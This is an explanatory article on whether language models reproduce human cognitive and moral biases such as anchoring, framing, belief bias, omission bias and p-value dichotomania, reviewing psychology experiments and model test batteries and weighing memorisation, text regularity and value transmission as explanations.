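# Human cognitive and moral biases in language models, and what they show about inherited values

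## What cognitive biases are, and why finding them in language models might matter

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. People give higher estimates after seeing a high number, even an arbitrary one, and they choose differently between the same two medical programmes when the description changes from lives saved to lives lost. Psychologists have documented such effects since the early 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make similar errors when researchers ask them similar questions, and they learned much of what they do from text that people wrote. If a model picks up even people's mistakes from their writing, perhaps it also picks up their values, meaning their dispositions to favour some outcomes and ways of acting over others. Whether the biases support that claim depends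 on how the models acquired them.

### Heuristics and biases in people

Much of the modern study of bias goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard problem with an easier one. They compared this to judging distance by eye. People see sharper objects as nearer, which usually works because distant objects look blurrier, but it leads them to overestimate distances when visibility is poor. Most heuristics work most of the time, but they cause biases in situations where the rule doesn't fit.

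In one of their experiments, people had to judge whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. With no other information, they correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 70 percent and 30 percent respectively. Then they read a short sketch of "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, which the experimenters had written to give no clue to his profession. Both sets of people now answered 50 percent, ignoring the proportions they had been given.

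Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

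A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same options described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, even though its outcome was the same as saving 200.

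Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by how people value gains and losses, which they judge from a starting point set by the wording. Each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better than the gamble. When they are described as lives lost, losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

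Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though that sounds false. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds true but doesn't follow. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students arguments like these and told them to assume the premises were true. The students accepted 92 percent of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed. They accepted 46 percent of the unbelievable conclusions that followed and 8 percent of those that didn't. Logic had some influence, but the students accepted invalid conclusions they found believable twice as often as valid ones they found unbelievable.

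The fourth effect, omission bias, is a preference for inaction over action when the outcomes do not justify it. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told 57 students about a tennis player, John, who wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. John recommends the dressing in some endings, while in another the opponent orders it himself and John does not warn him. Sixty-five percent of the students rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and one student rated it as worse. The effect shrank when the story made it clearer that the silent John had been about to recommend the dressing. In that version and a parallel story about a lying witness, 12 of 35 students who saw the intentions as equal still judged the action more harshly. A later preregistered study, *Omission bias*, reproduced one of the original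 experiments with 313 participants and added a design in which different people judged each version.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) found the same preference where lives were at stake. They described a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects. Anyone who wants the fewest deaths should accept a vaccine that kills up to 9 in 10,000. Of 53 students, 9 percent tolerated a risk that high in a compulsory programme and 23 percent tolerated none. When the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, the share that accepted the maximum risk rose to 47 percent. The students evidently objected to causing deaths that the disease would not have caused. Ritov and Baron also cautioned that the effect is far from universal, and that people in positions of responsibility sometimes favour action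 instead.

Omission bias bears on the question of inherited values more directly than anchoring does, because many people defend a moral difference between killing and letting die, while nobody defends letting a wheel of fortune sway their estimates. The defenders include philosophers such as Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock. Spranca and colleagues replied that these defences ultimately rest on intuitions about cases, and that the reliability of such intuitions is what is in dispute. They called the preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts a bias because their scenarios held intention, knowledge and outcome fixed, which in their view removes every good reason for the distinction. A reader who rejects that view will consider the preference a value rather than an error.

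### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Familiar AI assistants go through several stages of training.

In the first and largest stage, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum has no term for truth or sound judgment. If writers tend to make their shy, tidy characters librarians, a model lowers the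 sum by assigning "librarian" a high probability after such a description, even if the country has many more farmers than librarians. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests with good answers until it follows instructions. In preference tuning, they train it towards answers that people rate more highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Developers also train many recent models on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming.

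Different people's judgments shape the model at each of these stages. The base model learns from the text of millions of writers who didn't know it would be used for training. The later stages draw on a much smaller group of paid writers and raters, who follow a company's guidelines, and increasingly on text from other models. A bias in a finished assistant could come from any of these sources. Developers change these stages from one model to the next, so a result holds for a particular model at a particular date. Most published tests used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

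### Human associations in word statistics

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) provided evidence that text alone can carry human biases before today's assistants existed. It built on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words and pictures. Someone who sorts faster when pleasant words share a response key with flowers than with insects presumably associates flowers with pleasantness.

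A computer program has no comparable reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues measured similarity between words instead. They used GloVe, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) according to the company the word keeps in a large body of text, here a collection of web pages. Words from similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), a later study that took up the test, gives the association of a word w with two sets of words A and B as

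s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive score means that w is closer to the pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues used this method to recover a range of known human associations. Some were harmless, like the preference for flowers over insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched the facts about who works in which career. In the paper's preprint, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) also raised the possibility that exposure to everyday language alone could explain these biases in people.

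GloVe only places words near or far from each other and can't answer questions or choose between outcomes, so the finding is about associations. Framing effects and omission bias are patterns of choice, so testing for them requires a system that can respond to a described situation, as language models now can.

### Why errors are more informative than correct answers

Competent systems converge on correct answers, whatever their origin. For example, people, language models and pocket calculators can all work out that 7 times 8 is 56. Errors vary more, so when two systems make the same particular error, the match calls for an explanation. Editors of ancient texts have long relied on this. If two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake, they probably descend from a common source, whereas each may have preserved a correct reading independently.

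An answer is stronger evidence of human influence the more likely it is with that influence than without it. An observer learns little from a correct answer because it is very likely either way, but a peculiar human error can be many times more likely under human influence.

A bias that a model shares with people is stronger evidence of human influence when the match is more detailed. Any shift in a model's answers has to go one way or the other, so a single shift in the human direction (the direction in which the manipulation is known to move people) is weak evidence. A reversed bias, meaning a shift the other way, counts against simple copying. A match in finer structure would be stronger evidence. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, believability shifted acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 for invalid ones, and it would be harder to attribute a model's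 results to chance if they reproduced this imbalance. Even then, the match would suggest some human influence but not identify which kind, and the inference assumes that a system free of human influence would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the value-transmission explanation, a model shows a human bias because training on text gave it humanlike dispositions to judge and choose. Representing how people decide helps a model predict what they write about a difficult decision, and on this view the model came to use that representation in its own answers.

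According to the text-regularity explanation, the model reproduces patterns in human writing without having any such disposition. For example, the disease problem has been in textbooks for decades, often with the typical human answer printed beside it. A model could give that answer because it often follows the problem in the text the model was trained on.

The shared-constraint explanation is that people and models show the same bias because both solve similar problems with limited resources. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median guess was 2,250. The median was 512 when the same numbers were in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had time for only a few steps and extrapolated from there. Any system that had to stop early might err in the same direction, even if it had never learned from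 people.

The explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the wording, the answer format or the training stage at which they test the model.

| Explanation | New wording | New answer format | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value transmission | The bias survives new stories and phrasings, as long as the feature that moves people is still there | The bias follows the outcome, whichever word or letter stands for it | The bias is already present in the base model; later tuning may strengthen or weaken it |
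| Text regularity | The bias is strongest near familiar texts and fades or turns erratic away from them | The bias shifts with the answer words and their order, which have patterns of their own | The bias is already present in the base model; tuning changes which patterns of writing come out |
| Shared constraint | The bias survives rewording but grows with the difficulty of the problem | The format matters mainly through the room it leaves for working the problem out | The bias shrinks when training supplies a better method, and can arise without human examples of it |

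Answer format needs particular care because a yes–no bias can look like a human bias. A model with a yes–no bias tends to favour one of those words regardless of which outcome it stands for. If every question asks whether to act, a model that favours "no" will look the same as one that prefers inaction. Researchers can tell the two apart by also asking whether to refrain from acting, so that "no" means acting.

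The training stage at which a bias appears does little to distinguish value transmission from text regularity. Both explanations trace the bias to human text, so either would lead us to expect it in a base model. If the bias appeared only after preference tuning, that would count against both explanations and be a reason to examine the raters and the guidelines. Changes of wording are better at telling the two apart, but only by degrees, since a pattern of writing can be very general. A model that had absorbed the regularity "people blame the one who acts" from thousands of unrelated stories would also apply it to new ones, and it is hard to say how a regularity that general differs from a disposition.

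## Classic psychology experiments given to language models

The most direct way to look for human biases in a language model is to give it the experiments that revealed them in people. Many of these experiments are a short story followed by a question, so researchers can give the model nearly the same text and compare its answers with the published human results. Most such studies appeared between 2022 and 2025.

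### GPT-3 on the original problems

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave 12 well-known problems to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one, the Linda problem, the reader learns that a woman is outspoken, bright and politically active, then judges whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Most people choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

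Binz and Schulz classed all 12 of GPT-3's answers as humanlike, but they counted an answer as humanlike if it was either correct or a common human mistake. Six of the answers were correct, so only the six errors are possible signs of human influence. Binz and Schulz also set the model to always return its most probable answer, which gave them only one data point per problem.

Two of GPT-3's correct answers were on problems that most people get wrong. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the subject must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. People usually choose A and 4, but GPT-3 chose correctly. It also came close to the right answer on a problem about the colours of taxis, where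 people tend to ignore how common each colour is.

Other tests of GPT-3 also had mixed results. Binz and Schulz tested it for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's choices between gambles, and found three. GPT-3 showed a framing effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes even when they were worth slightly less on average, and a tendency to treat the difference between a 1 and a 2 percent chance as larger than the difference between 41 and 42 percent. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 reproduced several effects from experiments on words and numbers, but not anchoring, one of the most familiar human biases.

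*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* separated humanlike mistakes from other mistakes in several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Most of the wrong answers did not match a known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of answers that matched one, at 21.7 percent. GPT-4 had the highest share of answers classed as humanlike, at 73.3 percent, but that category includes correct answers, which must have made up at least two thirds of it.

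### The memorisation objection

Binz and Schulz pointed out a serious flaw in their own test. The problems are famous, so GPT-3's training text probably included them or close copies. GPT-3 could therefore have given the usual answer from memory without making any judgment about Linda or the cards. Memorisation could also explain its correct answer about the cards, because textbooks tend to print the solution next to the problem. But they also print the solution to the Linda problem, so exposure to textbooks did not have a uniform effect.

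Researchers can test whether a model is repeating a remembered answer by altering a famous problem so that the answer no longer fits. When Binz and Schulz reordered the four cards in the Wason selection task, GPT-3 chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the usual human mistake. The taxi problem states that 15 percent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 percent are green, but GPT-3 gave a 20 percent probability that the cab in an accident was black. Binz and Schulz also altered a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. GPT-3 still said 10 cents when the puzzle stated that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible. In these cases, GPT-3 seems to have responded more to the familiar wording than to the problem.

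A familiar format can still mislead newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which need an inventive reading, with questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine models in the study, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on the imitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned literally on most of them, while each of the other models treated more than a third as genuine riddles. In a separate check, the models had to complete riddles from a fragment, and the results suggested that they might have retrieved some answers to the genuine riddles from memory.

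Another reply is to keep the logic of a problem and change the story. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a study in which Suri and colleagues replaced Linda with a woman in a colourful coat who sits reading in a café. ChatGPT-3.5 still did not apply the conjunction rule, but its reasoning did not look much like human reasoning. It apparently reasoned that the woman had not confirmed her interest in reading, whereas the people who answered correctly understood that two things together are less likely than either alone.

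Memorisation can also hide a weakness. A model might solve the Linda problem because the name "Linda" often appears near the correct solution in its training data. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) sets out a test that shows the model a worked example before each new question. The person in the example is called Linda in one version and Bob in the other. If the model is reasoning, changing the name should turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. If it does better with Linda, the name itself must be helping.

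### A new problem with a tempting wrong answer

The most thorough reply is to write new problems. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski prepared 150 new items modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, that each have an obvious but wrong answer. They gave the items to ten OpenAI models and to 455 people, each of whom answered a few.

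In one item, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days. The question is how long the colony took to fill half the cave. The right answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but the tempting answer is 30, half of 60. For the older models, the researchers put "Question:" before the item and "Answer:" after it, then recorded the text the models produced next.

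GPT-1 replied "a lot", GPT-2 replied that the colony would take 60 days to double in size, and a small version of GPT-3 suggested about 10 days. These models evidently could not follow the problem. GPT-3-davinci-003, a much more capable model from 2022, gave the tempting answer of 30 days. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the colony's growth as a power of two, set it equal to half the cave's capacity and arrived at 59 days.

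The same sequence appeared across the 150 items:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

As the models improved, they therefore made the human error more often, eventually more often than people do, and then stopped making it. Hagendorff and colleagues found the same pattern with 50 new questions that contained a false assumption, such as one about the architect of the Sagrada Família "in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona). GPT-3-davinci-003 overlooked 72 percent of the mistakes and people overlooked 64 percent, while ChatGPT-4 caught 88 percent. The researchers counted an answer as an oversight only after checking that the model knew the relevant fact.

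Much of the improvement came with writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The ChatGPT models tended to do this, whereas GPT-3-davinci-003 usually replied in a few words. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the older model to use algebra, its rate of tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent because it often made other mistakes. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the items.

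These results fit the shared-constraint explanation fairly well. The older model made fewer of the typical errors when it could write out its reasoning, and later models had apparently learned a method that required less writing. It doesn't follow that the later models reasoned better in general. GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 12 to 92 percent correct on problems like the one about the bats after it saw seven solved examples, and it could have done this by subtracting one from the number of days. In their 2022 preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski considered it likely that ChatGPT's training had included enough similar puzzles to have the same effect. The problems were newly worded, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, but they could have memorised a method for solving them. Memorisation explains the results less well for the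 questions with false assumptions, which have no common method.

### Belief and logic

A model might also apply beliefs it already has to new problems. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models for the belief bias that Evans and colleagues had found in students. Lampinen's team wrote new arguments whose conclusions were believable, unbelievable or made of nonsense words. In 2023 they collected answers from several hundred people in the United Kingdom. They gave the same arguments to three base models (Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2) and two instruction-tuned ones (Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5).

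The people and all five models judged the arguments more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Like Evans and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues found that logic mattered less when a conclusion was believable. This was true of their human participants and three of the models, but not of Chinchilla or the smaller PaLM 2. Individual arguments that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models. The models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly, even after allowing for the type of argument and for accuracy. A crude preference for true-sounding sentences would not obviously produce all of these results.

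A bias towards one answer word could have distorted the results. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, several models called every argument valid. The researchers corrected for this by measuring how much the question raised the probability of each answer above its usual level. Without the correction, the effect of belief still appeared in the models that did not call everything valid. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference to the effect.

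The models resembled people less closely on the Wason selection task. Both people and models did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring passengers to have a passport to leave the country, than with arbitrary rules about what was on the cards, but the advantage was statistically uncertain in two of the models. People tended to make their usual mistake of picking the two cards that the rule mentioned. The models made this mistake less often and more often picked a card the rule did not apply to, although a different scoring method made some models' answers look more like people's.

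Earlier models had difficulty with the selection task, but more recent assistants mostly solve it, at least in familiar forms. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models outperformed a human control group on the selection task in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. When they estimated the frequency of words, however, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

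### Retelling a story

Bias can also affect which information people pass on. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a story and retells it, then the next person retells that version, as in the game of telephone. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five of these experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten the result, and then to shorten that result. They registered their predictions in advance and ran five chains for each experiment.

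ChatGPT kept the kinds of detail that people keep. It was more likely to keep details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking for her husband's boss, than details that did not. It also favoured bad events over good ones and social information over other facts. When a story mentioned a man "taking" an old woman's bag, ChatGPT's retellings mostly described him as a thief, though he might have been helping her. Its strongest bias was towards keeping information about threats. Given a list of statements about a running shoe, it kept the warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles and dropped less serious complaints.

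Memorisation is less of a concern here because a story has no famous answer to repeat. But some of the choices are sensible. The request about the shoe was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy it, and anyone giving advice should mention the risk of injury before the smell of the fabric. The preference for stereotypes is harder to justify this way, and it was the smallest effect Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured for a single kind of content.

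ChatGPT's retellings also differed from people's in their details. In the original experiment on stereotypes, people at first kept more of the information that went against the stereotype, and began to favour stereotypical details further down the chain. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary onward. It also kept more gossip than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions another study of model chains, by Chuang and colleagues, that found a strong, non-humanlike bias in the production of factual information.

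Acerbi and Stubbersfield argued that the training text is enough to explain the similarities. People may attend to threats and gossip because this helped their ancestors to survive, but that explanation cannot apply to ChatGPT. Its training text had already passed through many human retellings, so the stories that people like to repeat are more common in it.

### Treating statistical significance as a yes-or-no matter

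A more distinctive test is based on a habit of professional researchers. When they compare two treatments, they often report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments had the same effect. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost identical evidence, but researchers often treat the first as proof of a difference and the second as proof that there is none, an error critics call dichotomania.

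In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude three questions on which researchers had made this mistake. In the description question, one group of cancer patients lived for an average of 8.2 months and another for 7.5, and the model had to give the most accurate summary. The first group lived longer on average, whatever the p-value. In the prediction question, 52 percent of patients recovered with drug A and 44 percent with drug B, and the model had to say which drug gave a new patient the better chance. The decision question was which drug it would recommend.

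They asked each question 100 times at each of several p-values, in August and September 2024. They later added o3-mini, a model OpenAI released in January 2025 that works through a problem before answering. For five of the models, the table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 at a p-value of 0.049, then at 0.051.

| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
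| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |

On the prediction question, nine of the original 12 versions fell from at least 75 correct answers to 31 or fewer. McShane and colleagues counted drug A as correct at every p-value because no earlier studies exist in the question's scenario. A cautious statistician might instead say that the better drug cannot be determined, but would have no reason to change that answer between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051.

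McShane and colleagues tried to prevent the error by adding advice from the American Statistical Association, including a warning not to base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The advice did not help and sometimes made the answers worse. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and smallest Claude version, had answered the prediction question correctly every time. After it received the association's six principles, it gave no correct answers when the p-value was 0.051. The researchers suggested that the advice might have drawn more attention to p-values.

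This bias persisted in the more capable models, unlike the errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A model can find the mistake about the bats with a few steps of arithmetic, but when it reasons about p-values, it can repeat the convention of a 5 percent threshold. GPT-4o cited that threshold when asked to explain its answers. In a few trials without any p-value, it objected that the study did not state whether the difference was significant.

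The models almost certainly learned from people to place the jump at 0.05. Limited time or memory might lead any system to sort evidence into two categories, but nothing in mathematics favours 0.05 as the boundary. The models did not copy researchers in every respect, though. For one version of the description question, McShane and colleagues began each answer with a reminder that it referred only to the patients in the study. This had made little difference to researchers, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0 to 100 correct answers at 0.051. Some other models also changed their answers erratically between thresholds, or in the opposite direction to people.

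### Similar answers with different causes

Because all these experiments compare only answers, they can show that a model makes the same error as people but not why the errors match. Newly written questions can show that the model has not merely memorised a famous reply.

Lampinen and colleagues described two possible origins for the belief bias in their models. The models might have copied it from the many people who reason badly about unbelievable claims in the training text. Or they might have developed it because most of what people write is believable, so a model predicts text more accurately if it gives believable conclusions a higher probability. People could have acquired the bias for a similar reason, since most situations they meet agree with what they already believe. In that case, the models would have learned about the world from human text and developed the same error independently.

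There is less doubt about where the models got the threshold for statistical significance, because textbooks and papers state it openly. But knowing the source doesn't settle whether the models inherited anything like a value, since a model can learn to apply the threshold as it learns a rule of spelling. Lampinen and colleagues proposed testing belief bias more directly, by changing the text or the objective in a model's training and seeing which features produce the bias.

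## Large test batteries: which biases run in the human direction

A model that shares one human bias may not share others, and researchers who test only a few famous effects could happen to pick the ones that models reproduce. Test batteries reduce this problem by giving many models a large number of similar tests for many biases. The batteries published in 2025 and 2026 consistently show that irrelevant details can change a language model's answers, but their results are much less consistent on whether the answers change in the same direction as people's.

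### Pairs of prompts and a signed score

Most batteries use pairs of prompts. The control prompt describes a decision and asks for an answer on a numbered scale. The treatment prompt adds a feature that should not affect the answer. An anchoring test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to imagine being a marketing manager and choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment prompt first asked whether the manager intended to spend more than 87 percent. Each model answered the two prompts in separate conversations, so it could not compare them.

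Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores each pair as

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of options on the scale, and k is +1 if the added feature moves people up the scale or −1 if it moves them down. Dividing by n − 1, the longest possible move, keeps the score between −1 and +1. Suppose a model averages 5.0 on an 11-point scale without the feature and 6.6 with it. The score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16 if people also move up, and −0.16 if they move down.

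The size of the score shows how far an irrelevant feature moved the model, but only a positive sign points to human influence. Size alone can also mislead because it includes noise. Malberg and colleagues added a fake model that picked options at random. Its average score was zero with signs and 0.54 without them, higher than the real models' 0.30 to 0.40.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues wrote templates for 30 biases that are often discussed in writing about management. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 scenarios, such as a manager deciding whether to continue a drug trial. There were five versions of each pairing of bias and scenario, for a total of 30,000 tests. The researchers gave the tests to 20 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. They reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because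 models can favour an option for its position.

On average, 24 of the 30 biases ran in the human direction. Framing averaged 0.41 and was positive in all 20 models, while anchoring averaged 0.39 and was positive in 19. Seventeen of the 30 averages were small, between −0.07 and +0.15. The models also differed from each other. On the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with a majority, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 and Mistral Small 0.01.

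Two biases were clearly reversed. Status-quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. Of the 20 models, 18 leaned towards the alternative, and the average was −0.42. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. All 20 models leaned towards selling the asset that had fallen, and the average of −0.69 was the furthest from zero of any bias.

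Some of the scores are hard to interpret because the control and treatment prompts differ in ways that could reasonably change the answer. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the habit of seeking information that could not change a decision. The control prompt asked how confident the model was in a plan, and the treatment prompt asked whether it needed more information. A careful manager could be confident in a plan and still want to know more.

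The test for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can count a model as biased for choosing the option worth more on average. The model chose between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of winning a larger amount or losing as much as the sure gain. Malberg and colleagues describe the larger amount as more than twice the sure gain, and they counted a preference for the sure gain as loss aversion. But if the sure gain is 100, a gamble between winning 250 and losing 100 is worth only 75 on average, so a model could refuse it without being loss averse. The gamble is worth more than the sure gain on average only if the win exceeds 300.

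Malberg and colleagues took the human direction of each bias from the psychological literature and did not give their tests to people. Their results can therefore show whether a model's bias runs in the usual human direction, but not whether it is as strong as in people.

Knipper and colleagues tested models for eight biases in *The bias is in the details* (2025). According to Kraishan's summary, the models' behaviour was consistent with a bias in 18 to 57 percent of cases. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing but not to the other biases. The percentages do not subtract the cases in which a model moved in the opposite direction from the bias, so one cannot tell a humanlike bias from erratic answers from them alone.

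### Newer models and apparent reversals

Kraishan's October 2026 preprint reused 30 of the tests by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. It tested seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

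Besides anchoring, framing, loss aversion and availability, the tests covered confirmation bias (discounting information that contradicts an earlier judgment) and escalation of commitment (staying with a failing plan because one chose it oneself). The two sets of averages in the table use different formulas, so their signs are easier to compare than their sizes.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan | Was Kraishan's result reliable across the five tests? |
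|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.139 | No |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 | No |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven, and availability was negative in six. But five tests per bias are too few to establish most of these results. For example, the 95 percent interval for loss aversion ran from −0.914 to +0.031 because the size of the bias varied across the five tests.

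Kraishan hypothesizes that preference tuning may have pushed the newer models past neutrality. Earlier training weakened some human biases, and further training towards "rational" answers might have reversed them. Kraishan notes that the two studies also differed in how many tests they used and how they sampled the answers.

More simply, the negative signs may come from the scoring. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and set k so that a humanlike shift comes out positive. Kraishan reports using the k supplied with Malberg's tests but subtracts in the opposite order. Unless the analysis also changed k, a humanlike shift would come out negative.

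In the framing test, for example, the control prompt describes something by its success rate and the treatment prompt by its failure rate, so people rate it lower in the treatment version. Suppose a model's rating falls from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale, as a person's might, and k is +1. Malberg and colleagues' formula divides the difference by the larger answer, giving (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40. Kraishan's formula gives (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33. These values are close to the averages in the table, even though both come from the same pair of ratings.

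This problem may not affect anchoring. The full formula in the original battery can measure each answer's distance from a reference number such as the anchor. An answer that moves towards a high anchor also rises, so both methods would give it a positive score. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and the released code may correct for the difference. Until someone confirms that, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models are biased in the opposite direction to people, especially since it would be strange for all seven models to prefer a product described by its failures.

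### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

Kraishan's main question was whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. The signs of the shifts don't affect the answer, because Kraishan compared their sizes. The reasoning models' shifts were 0.031 larger on average than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was not reliable (95 percent interval from −0.010 to +0.074). The reasoning model did not have the smaller average shift in any of the four families.

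Kraishan also limited the models' reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more tokens. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative. Kraishan reads this as a drift away from the human direction, but if the signs are wrong, the scores drifted towards it.

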